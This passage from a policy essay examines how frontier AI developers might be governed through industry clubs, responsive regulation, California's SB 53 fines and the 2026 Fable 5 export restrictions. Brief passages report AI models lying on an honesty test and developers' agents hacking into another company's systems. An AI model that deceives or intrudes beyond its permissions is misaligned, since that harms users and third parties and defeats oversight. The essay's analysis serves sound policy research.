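| Few firms | Yes | No, about 180 in the association | Holds |
| Shared reputation | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, after Bhopal | Disputed |
| Visible conduct | Mostly, to INPO's inspectors | Accidents yes, compliance with the codes no | Mostly fails |
| Safety that pays the firm | Largely | For accidents, not for pollution | Holds for some risks, fails for pausing |
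| Credible outside threat | The NRC can close a plant | New legislation | Disputed |
| Power to discipline members | Grades, insurance and appeals to the board | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Fails |

Small groups find it easier to cooperate because each member can see that its own conduct matters. Frontier AI developers are a small group. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects that an American industry regulator would have perhaps a dozen members. But one absentee matters a great deal in a group that size. According to Thomas, xAI was the only major American developer that did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body for coordinating on risk, in April 2026. An American regulator would also have no authority over Chinese developers such as Zhipu.ai.

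It is harder to judge whether frontier AI developers share a reputation. Barnett and King's results suggest that a crisis makes outsiders treat an industry as a single thing, and frontier AI has not yet had a disaster like Bhopal. There are some signs that developers share a common fate. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to the advocacy group ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. But a customer who stops trusting one developer can switch to another, whereas a household in the 1980s could not switch electric utilities. A scandal at one company could therefore help its rivals, unless it was bad enough to bring in regulation for everyone.

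Outsiders can see part of what developers do by comparing their frameworks with what they release. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), reports several discrepancies that the watchdog group The Midas Project found this way. For instance, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on it, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

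OpenAI's case was less clear. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity but did not clearly apply the safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts disagreed with OpenAI, and no independent body could settle the question before the release.

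These disputes concern documents, but outsiders know much less about how well a company tests its models or what it does with them internally. King and Lenox needed the emissions reports that the law required from factories to show that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who might see more. But the evaluators would still need to find what people were hiding, which INPO's inspectors failed to do at Peach Bottom.

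### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Some safety measures plainly serve a developer's own interests. A company that lets someone steal its model's weights loses a very expensive asset, and one whose agents hack into another company's systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did, can expect angry customers and lawsuits. Holding back a finished model serves those interests less clearly, because the developer bears the cost immediately while rivals take its customers.

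Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

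Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Such pressure is still a serious weakness in any rule under which a company decides whether its own product has triggered an expensive delay.

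One defense of the revision is that a promise the company expects to keep is worth more than a stricter one that tempts it to misjudge its models. Gallagher concludes, more harshly, that if the developer with the strongest commitments gives way, the others will follow. She also reports that Anthropic had written a separate and thinner framework to comply with California's SB 53, so the state could not enforce the promise to pause. On either view, a pause was too great a sacrifice for one company to promise alone. That is a strong argument against unilateral promises but a weaker one against industry self-regulation, which would put rivals under the same rule. Self-regulation was easier for nuclear operators partly because they hardly competed with each other.

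### Whether anyone can make developers cooperate

An outside threat can make up for some of these weaknesses, but the threat to developers is erratic. The federal interventions of June 2026 showed that the government can hold up a release, which costs a company far more than a fine under SB 53. But American law still set no standard of adequacy, and in March the White House had asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing federal safety requirements in their place. A developer could reasonably fear government action in 2026 and still not know what conduct would prevent it. By contrast, the NRC had made specific complaints to Philadelphia Electric for years before the shutdown.

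The industry also has no way to discipline its own members. The Frontier Model Forum lacks compulsory membership and statutory authority, as Thomas points out, and the White House Accord sets no penalties. The chemical association strengthened Responsible Care by making independent certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. AI developers could adopt the same requirement fairly easily, but agreeing to slow down together would be legally riskier, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

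In September 2026 some industry leaders called for that kind of agreement anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. But Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

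Anthropic committed immediately only to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordinating the pace requires rivals to agree on a limit, check compliance and punish violations. If developers agreed on a pace without inspections or penalties, the agreement would resemble Responsible Care more than INPO, and each company would have the same reason to abandon it that Anthropic gave in February.

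## Voluntary safety programmes as clubs

A voluntary programme can reduce free riding if it gives its members a reputation that other firms can't use. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2005) call such a programme a club, a term from the economic theory of goods such as golf courses. The owner of a golf course can keep out people who haven't paid, and until the course gets crowded, one member's round takes nothing from another's. A voluntary programme's brand works the same way. Members earn it mostly by doing what the programme requires, such as managing pollution better, which also benefits the public.

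The theory assumes that some customers, investors and officials would reward a careful firm if they could recognise one. But outsiders can't easily check a firm's claim to be careful, and the firm may go back on it. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) argues that a programme may be more credible because its rules are harder to change than one firm's policy. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members agree. By contrast, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause without such a vote.

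A club's designers have to get firms to join and then prevent shirking, in which members benefit from the club's brand without doing the work that membership requires.

### The conditions for joining and complying

Stricter rules make a club's brand more valuable, but fewer firms can afford to follow them. The club also has to choose how to check on its members. Potoski and Prakash describe three tools, which they call "swords": outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

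A simple model shows how these choices interact. Let B be what a member gains compared with a firm outside the club, including any penalty that customers or governments impose on outsiders. C is the cost of meeting the club's standard, and M is each member's cost of going through the club's checks. A firm that intends to follow the rules will join if

B ≥ C + M

Once inside, the firm could shirk and save C. But with probability p the club will catch it and expel it, so that it loses B, and the club may also impose a fine, F. The firm will comply if

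p × (B + F) ≥ C

Audits make compliance more likely by raising p, but they also make joining less attractive by raising M. Disclosure can raise p more cheaply because journalists and rivals do some of the checking, though members may not want to reveal their problems. Sanctions achieve nothing if the club never catches anyone, and audits achieve little if firms that fail them keep their membership. A firm that doesn't intend to comply won't count C among its costs, so almost any brand will attract it to a club with weak checks.

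### A worked example

Suppose there are ten equally risky developers. Membership of a safety club is worth $80 million a year to two of them, which sell to cautious customers, and $30 million to each of the other eight. The club can expel members but not fine them. Its founders are considering three designs:

| | Strict club | Lax club | Middle club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of meeting the standard (C) | $50 million | $5 million | $20 million |
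| Cost of checks (M) | $10 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| Chance of catching a shirker (p) | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Reduction in a complying member's risk | 50% | 5% | 20% |

Only the two developers with cautious customers join the strict club, because membership costs $60 million a year. They follow the rules because breaking them would save each developer $50 million but cost it $64 million on average. The club halves the risk from two of the ten developers, so the industry's total risk falls by only a tenth.

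All ten join the lax club. The eight shirk, because this saves them $5 million and costs them $3 million on average. The other two comply at first, but customers eventually learn that most members ignore the rules and stop trusting the brand. Once membership is worth less than $50 million to these two, they have no reason to comply either, and the club no longer makes any developer safer.

The middle club does best. All ten join and comply, and total risk falls by a fifth. But if membership becomes less impressive because everyone has it, and its value to the eight falls below $25 million, they will leave.

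The example leaves out one benefit of strictness. A stricter club's brand should be worth more, but only if customers can tell that the club is stricter.

### The evidence from ISO 14001

ISO launched ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in 1996. Like a frontier safety framework, it requires a management system and doesn't set a limit on harm. To get a certificate, a facility must review its environmental practices, write and carry out a plan, and decide who is responsible for what. In the programme's early years, setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

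There were good reasons to expect the programme to fail. It admitted facilities with bad records and didn't require them to show better compliance with the law to stay. Apart from an annual audit for recertification, it seemed to have no way to punish members that broke its rules.

Potoski and Prakash nevertheless found that joining improved compliance. Their 2005 study covered 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air laws, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking those laws. After adjusting for differences between facilities that joined and those that didn't, they estimated that joining cut this share by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

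Most of that estimate comes from the adjustment. Certified facilities spent 11.4 percent of the time out of compliance, compared with 12.5 percent for the others, a gap of about one percentage point. The estimate implies that the certified facilities would have spent about 19 percent of the time out of compliance if they hadn't joined. That may be right, since the result held up in several other versions of the analysis, but the study could not rule out that other voluntary programmes caused some of the improvement.

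In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a later review, they describe the improvement in environmental performance across several countries as modest.

Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because it required outside audits, while Responsible Care's members graded themselves. In the model's terms, the audits raised p enough for the risk of losing the certificate to matter, even without fines. This is plausible, but the programmes differed in other ways too. For example, the chemical association required its members to join Responsible Care, while ISO 14001 had no such rule.

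### Which firms join, and why expulsion matters

Firms with poor records often have the most to gain from a good reputation. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one programme, the firms that joined tended to pollute more than those that didn't, but in another, cleaner firms were more likely to join.

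The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms, unlike the less successful ones, had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox and Nash conjectured that expulsion might explain the difference, because a firm that expects to be expelled has little reason to join. Four programmes are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from that of other differences between them.

Lenox adds that a firm with no intention of improving might join for legal protection. If it is sued after an accident, it can point out that it followed the same management practices as its competitors, which may help to show that it wasn't wilfully negligent. Membership therefore works a little like insurance, but the careful members bear the burden of providing it because their conduct makes the programme respectable.

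Attracting bad firms isn't always a failure, since they have the most room to improve. When Potoski and Prakash looked only at facilities with perfect records, the estimated benefit of ISO 14001 was smaller. The danger is that a club admits bad firms and doesn't improve them.

### What frontier developers gain from membership

The Frontier Model Forum, to which every major American developer except xAI belonged in April 2026, is the closest thing the AI industry has to a club. It has no legal powers, and Thomas notes that it has no government oversight either. The heaviest penalty such a body can impose is expulsion. Expelling OpenAI or Google would greatly weaken the Forum's claim to represent the industry, so the threat would not be very credible.

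The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord are even weaker as clubs, because neither set up a body that could expel a signatory. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, and in August 2025 the Midas Project accused it of breaking its own framework. xAI signed the accord a year later.

The value of membership also depends on who notices it. Customers are unlikely to reward developers much for promises about catastrophic risk. A bank will pay more for a model that keeps its own data secure, but has much less reason to pay more for one that won't help a stranger build a biological weapon. Potoski and Prakash make a similar point about organic food, which sells partly because people think it is healthier for them.

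Employees may care more, and Thomas mentions a series of high-profile resignations over safety. But employees can see how their company behaves, so they need a brand less than outsiders do. Investors could value membership as protection against lawsuits, but Thomas argues that a company that spends more on safety may lose investors because it releases its models later.

Governments also seem to have mattered for ISO 14001. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed considered it important, while only one of three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers. Facilities that received more inspections were also more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash's review reports a similar pattern in a US Environmental Protection Agency programme on toxic chemicals. The agency had promised members no special treatment, but its inspection rate fell by 6.6 percent for members and rose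 by 8 percent for other firms.

A government can make club membership valuable, for example by buying only from members, but it can also demand too little of the club. Potoski and Prakash note that George W. Bush's administration set up voluntary climate programmes in place of binding rules. A government that would rather not regulate AI may likewise accept a weak club, leaving developers no reason to build a stronger one.

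Firms outside these clubs don't seem to lose much. xAI joined the White House Accord without belonging to the Forum, and Microsoft and Amazon face no penalty under the Accord for not signing it. B in the model is therefore probably small, and developers join because C is small too.

### When nearly every large firm belongs

Forum membership can't help a customer choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all three belong. Potoski and Prakash point out that a programme with universal membership does little to identify the leaders. Outsiders may then punish a firm for staying out without rewarding any firm for joining.

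Near-universal membership still helps the industry protect its reputation and agree on common tests. But an association that tries to police its members can drive them away. Nash observes that trade associations have policed their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The public may be close to seeing frontier AI this way, but the Forum cannot make members stay.

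SB 53 has also made some of these promises legal duties by requiring large developers to publish a framework. A club's brand is supposed to show that members do more than they have to, so signing the Seoul commitments is weaker evidence of extra effort by a large developer than it was in 2024.

One remedy is to have levels of membership, so that a strict standard at the top doesn't exclude everyone else. LEED, a programme for green buildings, awards Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI may have started something similar when they promised to admit outside evaluators. Other developers will join this informal upper tier only if governments or customers treat the two companies better than their rivals.

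### What the theory predicts, and how to test it

If club theory is right, the Forum and the signatory agreements will keep nearly all their members as long as membership requires little, but will change those members' conduct only slightly. A burdensome new rule will drive some members out unless membership also becomes more valuable. Members will probably be most likely to keep promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a framework, and least likely to keep promises about the quality of their internal tests.

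The value of the brand is the easiest part to test. Potoski and Prakash's review describes a study in which women, but not men, were more likely to buy clothes if they knew that the clothing was covered by a programme to reduce water pollution. Researchers could run a similar test on corporate buyers of AI by telling a random half of them which developers belong to the Forum and measuring whether this changes which developer they choose or how much they will pay.

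It is much harder to test whether membership makes developers safer. The usual method is to compare members with similar non-members before and after they join, but there are only a few frontier developers and nearly all of them have joined. Researchers also need a measure of safety that doesn't come from the developers' own publicity. California's annual figures on safety incidents won't provide one, because the state will anonymise them so that nobody can match an incident to a developer.

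If Anthropic and OpenAI let the new evaluators publish what they find, researchers would have a better opportunity to test whether the two companies keep more of their promises as the chance of getting caught rises. Known violations would probably increase at first simply because someone was looking, so a fair test would have to run for several years.

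## Responsive regulation and the need for a severe sanction in reserve

A government has stronger penalties than an industry club. It can fine a company, prosecute it or shut it down. It has to decide when to use those powers and when to rely on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that a regulator should start with persuasion, get tougher if the firm doesn't cooperate, and forgive it once it does. They also claim a gentle approach works only if firms believe the regulator can be very harsh. If they are right, the small fines in American state AI laws are a more serious weakness than they seem, because they also make persuasion less effective.

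### Why punishment and persuasion each fail alone

Punishment is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes every breach will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Firms respond to prosecution by looking for loopholes, and the government writes narrower rules to close them. Inspectors end up checking for simple, visible violations while the underlying problems continue.

Punishment also antagonises people who meant to comply. Braithwaite interviewed managers and watched inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies. He found that many managers took costly measures because the law required it or because they thought it was right, even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. An inspector who treats these people as cheats gives them a reason to resist, and firms in the same trade teach each other how to resist.

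Persuasion alone fails because some firms take advantage of it. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price control office during the Second World War. He thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This was one official's impression, but it explains how the treatment of a few firms can affect how most firms behave.

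A regulator often can't tell in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with, partly because firms are divided internally. One nursing home administrator told researchers that without inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor". The staff who run safety evaluations at an AI company may need the same outside support to influence its executives.

### The game behind tit-for-tat

Ayres and Braithwaite built on the work of the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game. In his example, a firm can comply with the aims of a pollution law or evade them. The regulator can cooperate by overlooking technical violations, or it can insist on every rule. The table shows the firm's annual cost and the amount of pollution removed.

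| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. The firm therefore evades and the regulator is strict, which costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons, although both would prefer a cost of $2 million and 100 tons removed.

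If they meet repeatedly, the regulator can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the firm's last move. Whether this works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much the firm cares about costs in the next round compared with costs now. Let g be what the firm gains by cheating in the current round, and L what it loses in each later round once cooperation has broken down. Cheating doesn't pay if

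g ≤ L × δ / (1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ g / (g + L)

In Scholz's example, g and L are both $1 million, so δ must be at least one half. The same threshold applies to a firm that cheats once and then returns to compliance, because it saves $1 million now and pays an extra $2 million in the next round.

Scholz's δ also includes the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a firm values next year's money at 95 percent of this year's but sees only a 50 percent chance of meeting the regulator again. Its δ is 0.475, so it cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a firm that cares only about profit and deals with the regulator once.

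The size of the penalty also matters. If cheating gains the firm $100 million and L is still $1 million, δ has to be at least 0.99. Almost no company is that patient, so a regulator with only small penalties can't rely on tit-for-tat when a lot of money is at stake.

### The two pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite turn tit-for-tat into an enforcement pyramid. In their example, a regulator first tries persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If these fail, it moves to a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid is wide at the base because most cases should end there.

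Another pyramid applies to a whole industry. The government starts by allowing self-regulation. If the industry abuses this freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to detailed rules with automatic punishment. An industry association that fears the next step has a reason to discipline its own members.

A severe sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid makes persuasion work better because a firm can otherwise gain by stalling. Delay postpones the cost of compliance, and the firm may win concessions while it negotiates. Stalling gains it much less if every refusal brings a heavier penalty. The sanction at the top, loss of a licence, also stops firms that fines don't influence, whatever their motives.

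But a severe sanction isn't enough by itself. If a broadcasting regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, it will rarely use it, and stations will know this. The regulator also needs intermediate penalties that the public would consider fair for ordinary breaches. Small penalties alone aren't enough either. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the American workplace safety agency for "flea-bite fines", which annoyed firms without frightening them.

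Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence on severe powers is suggestive. An earlier survey of 96 Australian regulators found some with enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, that they almost never used. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". But the survey couldn't measure whether the agencies achieved their goals, and an agency may also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it. The book's remedy for capture is tripartism, which gives public-interest groups the power to watch the regulator.

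### What the tests found

Parker and Nielsen studied how Australian businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Businesses that saw it as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes towards compliance. The theory predicts this, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC that way. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a business that already complies may find the regulator fairer.

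Responsive regulation is hard to test as a whole because it has more than one version. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) distinguishes a tit-for-tat version from one based on restorative justice, which emphasises repairing harm and restoring trust. A regulator that followed the sequence of penalties exactly but treated firms with contempt would satisfy only the tit-for-tat version.

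In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had promised to audit their own compliance, a commitment closer to a frontier safety framework. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

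Ayres and Braithwaite's theory relies on a severe sanction, but they say that a regulator's power should be "threatening but never threatened", so that firms know about it without an inspector having to mention it. Short and Toffel's findings, including the result about explicit threats, fit that advice fairly well. They are stronger evidence for inspection than for the power to close a firm. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else*, a summary of the research, that firms respond more to regulators' "watchful eyes" than to their "shaking fists". California's SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect a developer, so it lacks the feature that Short and Toffel's study supports most directly.

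### When one breach is one too many

Baldwin and Black (2008) argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* that gradual escalation may not suit potentially catastrophic risks. Inspectors can usually intervene several times at a nursing home that neglects its residents before the worst harm occurs. But a developer that publishes the weights of a model capable of helping a novice build a biological weapon can't get them back, so a warning letter would come too late. The company also might not survive long enough for the regulator to escalate.

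One reply is that the regulator can escalate in response to earlier failures. It could warn a developer that omits a test, fine it if it does so again, and block its next release if it still hasn't run the test. Another is that the regulator can start higher up the pyramid when the danger is severe. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves warn against choosing "a fly swatter to stop a charging bull", although Baldwin and Black acknowledge an argument for trying persuasion first where possible, since firms comply more willingly with a regulator they consider fair.

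These replies justify the pyramid only if the regulator learns about the early failures and can stop a release immediately. Baldwin and Black illustrate how hard detection can be with sea fishing in England, where inspectors could check only a small proportion of boats and landings, and nobody could tell how many breaches they missed. Frontier developers are far fewer than fishing boats, but a developer can easily hide an omitted or badly run test if nobody outside the company has access.

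Baldwin and Black also point out that competition or an industry's culture may influence a firm more than its regulator does. In that case, starting at the base with every firm wastes time, and the regulator should go straight to tougher measures with firms that it already knows won't listen. This is sensible for a developer that has repeatedly broken its own framework, but works less well for a new one with no record.

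Inspectors may also fail to apply the theory as intended. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) studied food inspectors through observation, interviews and a survey. The inspectors treated similar cases differently, and firms tended to find them more coercive than the inspectors intended. A regulator of a dozen AI developers could be more consistent than a large inspectorate, because the same senior staff could review every case. It would still have to explain its intentions clearly, since a developer that mistakes advice for a threat may call its lawyers.

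### The pyramid for frontier AI

| Rung | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No office has the job of reviewing frameworks | DIGIT, the state's AI office, reviews frameworks | The AI Office can discuss problems with a developer | Informal requests to delay or limit a release |
| Formal demands | Reports that the law requires | Reports that the law requires, and any rules DIGIT makes | Demands for documents, and tests of the model | None in a frontier safety statute |
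| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for breaking a safety framework |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | None in SB 53 | None in the framework provisions | The Commission can call for it and fine a developer that refuses | Export controls |

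California's enforcement pyramid lacks a severe sanction at the top and has little persuasion at the base. The Attorney General can sue, but no specialist agency talks to developers regularly about their frameworks. New York will have such an agency, which makes persuasion more practical, but the state's maximum fine is still small. In both states, a developer that refuses to change can treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Some American proposals would add powers to shut down a model or obtain an injunction against its developer.

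The EU comes closest to the pyramid in the book. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can start with discussion, then demand information, run its own tests, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. These powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, so developers have had little time to learn whether the Commission will use them. None of the four columns includes the loss of a licence, because developers don't need one.

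### Fines measured in minutes

SB 53 requires a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest developers now earn far more than that. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The table shows how long a company of each size would take to earn enough to pay the maximum fine for a single violation.

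| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million a year | Company with $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 17.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation, $3 million | 2.2 days | 24 minutes |
| EU, 3 percent of turnover | 11 days | 11 days |

The Anthropic figure is unaudited. It also overstates what the company earned over the previous year, because it is an annualised figure, which scales a recent period's revenue up to twelve months. The EU would use turnover in the previous financial year, which was probably much lower. For the smaller company, the EU's €15 million minimum could slightly exceed 3 percent of that turnover.

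These uncertainties hardly affect the comparison for California. If Anthropic's true revenue were a tenth of the reported figure, the company would still take in enough to pay the maximum fine in less than an hour and a half. The state can fine a company separately for each violation, but at the reported rate even a hundred maximum fines would total less than fourteen hours' revenue.

A company deciding whether to delay a release will compare the fine with the revenue it would lose by waiting. If a week's delay costs more than $1 million, a company that cares only about money will release the model and pay the fine. This comparison is rough, because revenue isn't profit and a lawsuit also brings legal costs and bad publicity.

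### The restrictions on Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring it to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

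The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

Because the letter was private, the public account of the government's reasons comes largely from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and nobody has published the evidence needed to judge its claim.

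The government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026: *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). In a letter that Ghaffary and Eastland describe, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had promised to deter and address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

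The restrictions lasted eighteen days. At the annualised rate that Reuters later reported, Anthropic's revenue in that time would be about $3.2 billion. Nobody has published how much of its revenue came from the two models, but losing 1 percent of that sum would have meant losing $32 million, or 32 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

The episode appears to contradict Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that a regulator with only a drastic sanction will rarely dare to use it. The government used it and got promises from Anthropic within three weeks. Other companies noticed. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners approved by the government. Ayres and Braithwaite expect such lessons to spread through an industry after a regulator makes an example of one firm.

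But the government skipped the steps that would have let developers learn how to avoid the sanction. Anthropic had worked with officials to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and its statement mentions no formal warning or deadline before the order. The government did not publicly accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or its own safety framework. Ayres and Braithwaite want a regulator to escalate patiently and give plenty of warning, so that firms see it as fair as well as strong. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

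The government may have had a good reason to hurry. If officials believed that attackers could already get dangerous help from Fable 5, starting at the base would have made little sense, though they could still have told Anthropic what the danger was. The government also might not be able to do the same again. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that it raised legal questions about whether such controls can regulate access to AI models. If a court ruled that they cannot, the federal government could lose its most severe sanction.

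### Whether anything else can replace the top

Concern about reputation deters some executives even when profits aren't at risk. Ayres and Braithwaite cite interviews at large companies that had been through scandals, where managers cared deeply about bad publicity although it had seldom done serious financial damage. Publicity could therefore strengthen the lower rungs of enforcement, but it can't stop a company willing to endure it.

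An insurer could refuse to cover an AI developer that skipped its tests, just as a poor INPO grade could raise a nuclear plant's premiums. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to have insurance before releasing a model, so a rich company could go without. Refusing cover would be a severe sanction only if the law made insurance compulsory.

The threat of legislation works through the pyramid of strategies, and it is most useful when an industry can avoid a strict law by behaving well. That threat was weak at the federal level in 2026. A new law would also apply to the whole industry, so a reckless developer would bear only part of the burden it provoked. Legislatures also take months to act, which is too slow to stop a company that plans to release a dangerous model next week.

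Procurement is a better candidate because a government can exclude one company quickly without a new law. In March 2026, the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract negotiations broke down, and the company considered the threat serious enough to sue. Other developers learned nothing about safety from the designation because it arose from a contract dispute. A government that publicly tied its contracts to safety testing could use exclusion as an intermediate sanction between a fine and a ban. It would still need a ban for the worst cases, because a company that loses government customers can still sell to everyone else. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 to the public three months after the Pentagon's decision.

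## Requiring firms to manage their own risks

A larger fine would give developers a stronger reason to obey SB 53, but their main duty would still be to write a plan and follow it. American regulators have required similar plans since the 1990s to prevent food poisoning, chemical accidents and toxic pollution. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach and explained when it should work better than ordinary rules.

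### Rules about plans, actions and results

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into three stages: planning, acting, and the results, some of which harm other people. A technology standard applies to the firm's actions, for example by requiring a juice maker to pasteurise. A performance standard applies to the results, for example by requiring the juice maker to reduce germs by a set proportion using any method. Management-based regulation applies to planning. It requires the firm to study its own risks and write procedures to control them, and usually to follow those procedures too.

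The best-known example is a food safety system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. A firm has to:

1. list what could go wrong at each stage of production;
2. find the "critical control points", the steps where it can remove a hazard or make it acceptably small;
3. set a limit for each of these points, such as a minimum temperature;
4. decide how, and how often, to check that it is meeting the limit;
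5. fix the cause if it misses a limit, and keep the affected food off the market;
6. keep records and evaluate whether the plan works.

The government can inspect the plan and the records, but the firm chooses the limits and the methods.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that technology standards work best when firms are alike and their technology is stable, because one method then suits them all. Performance standards work best when the government can measure results cheaply. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither condition holds. Food processors, for example, use different ingredients, equipment and buildings, and perishable food sometimes has to leave the factory before laboratory results arrive.

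Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, because nobody can measure a model's contribution to catastrophic cyberattacks before one happens, and test scores are only a rough substitute. Whether it meets the condition about variety is less clear. The American workplace standard on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 facilities, while perhaps a dozen frontier developers build fairly similar products. But Coglianese and Lazer also count an industry as varied if its technology changes quickly, as frontier AI does. The case for planning duties therefore depends more on the speed of change than on differences between companies.

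### Leashes and guardrails

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the theory to AI. It compares fixed rules to guardrails, which work on a road because engineers know where the road goes. AI has so many uses, and changes so fast, that regulators can't know where to put the guardrails. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable won't prevent discrimination if a model can infer race from zip codes. The paper prefers regulation that works like a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects other people only while somebody holds it. The law would require AI companies to hold the leash by managing the risks of their own systems.

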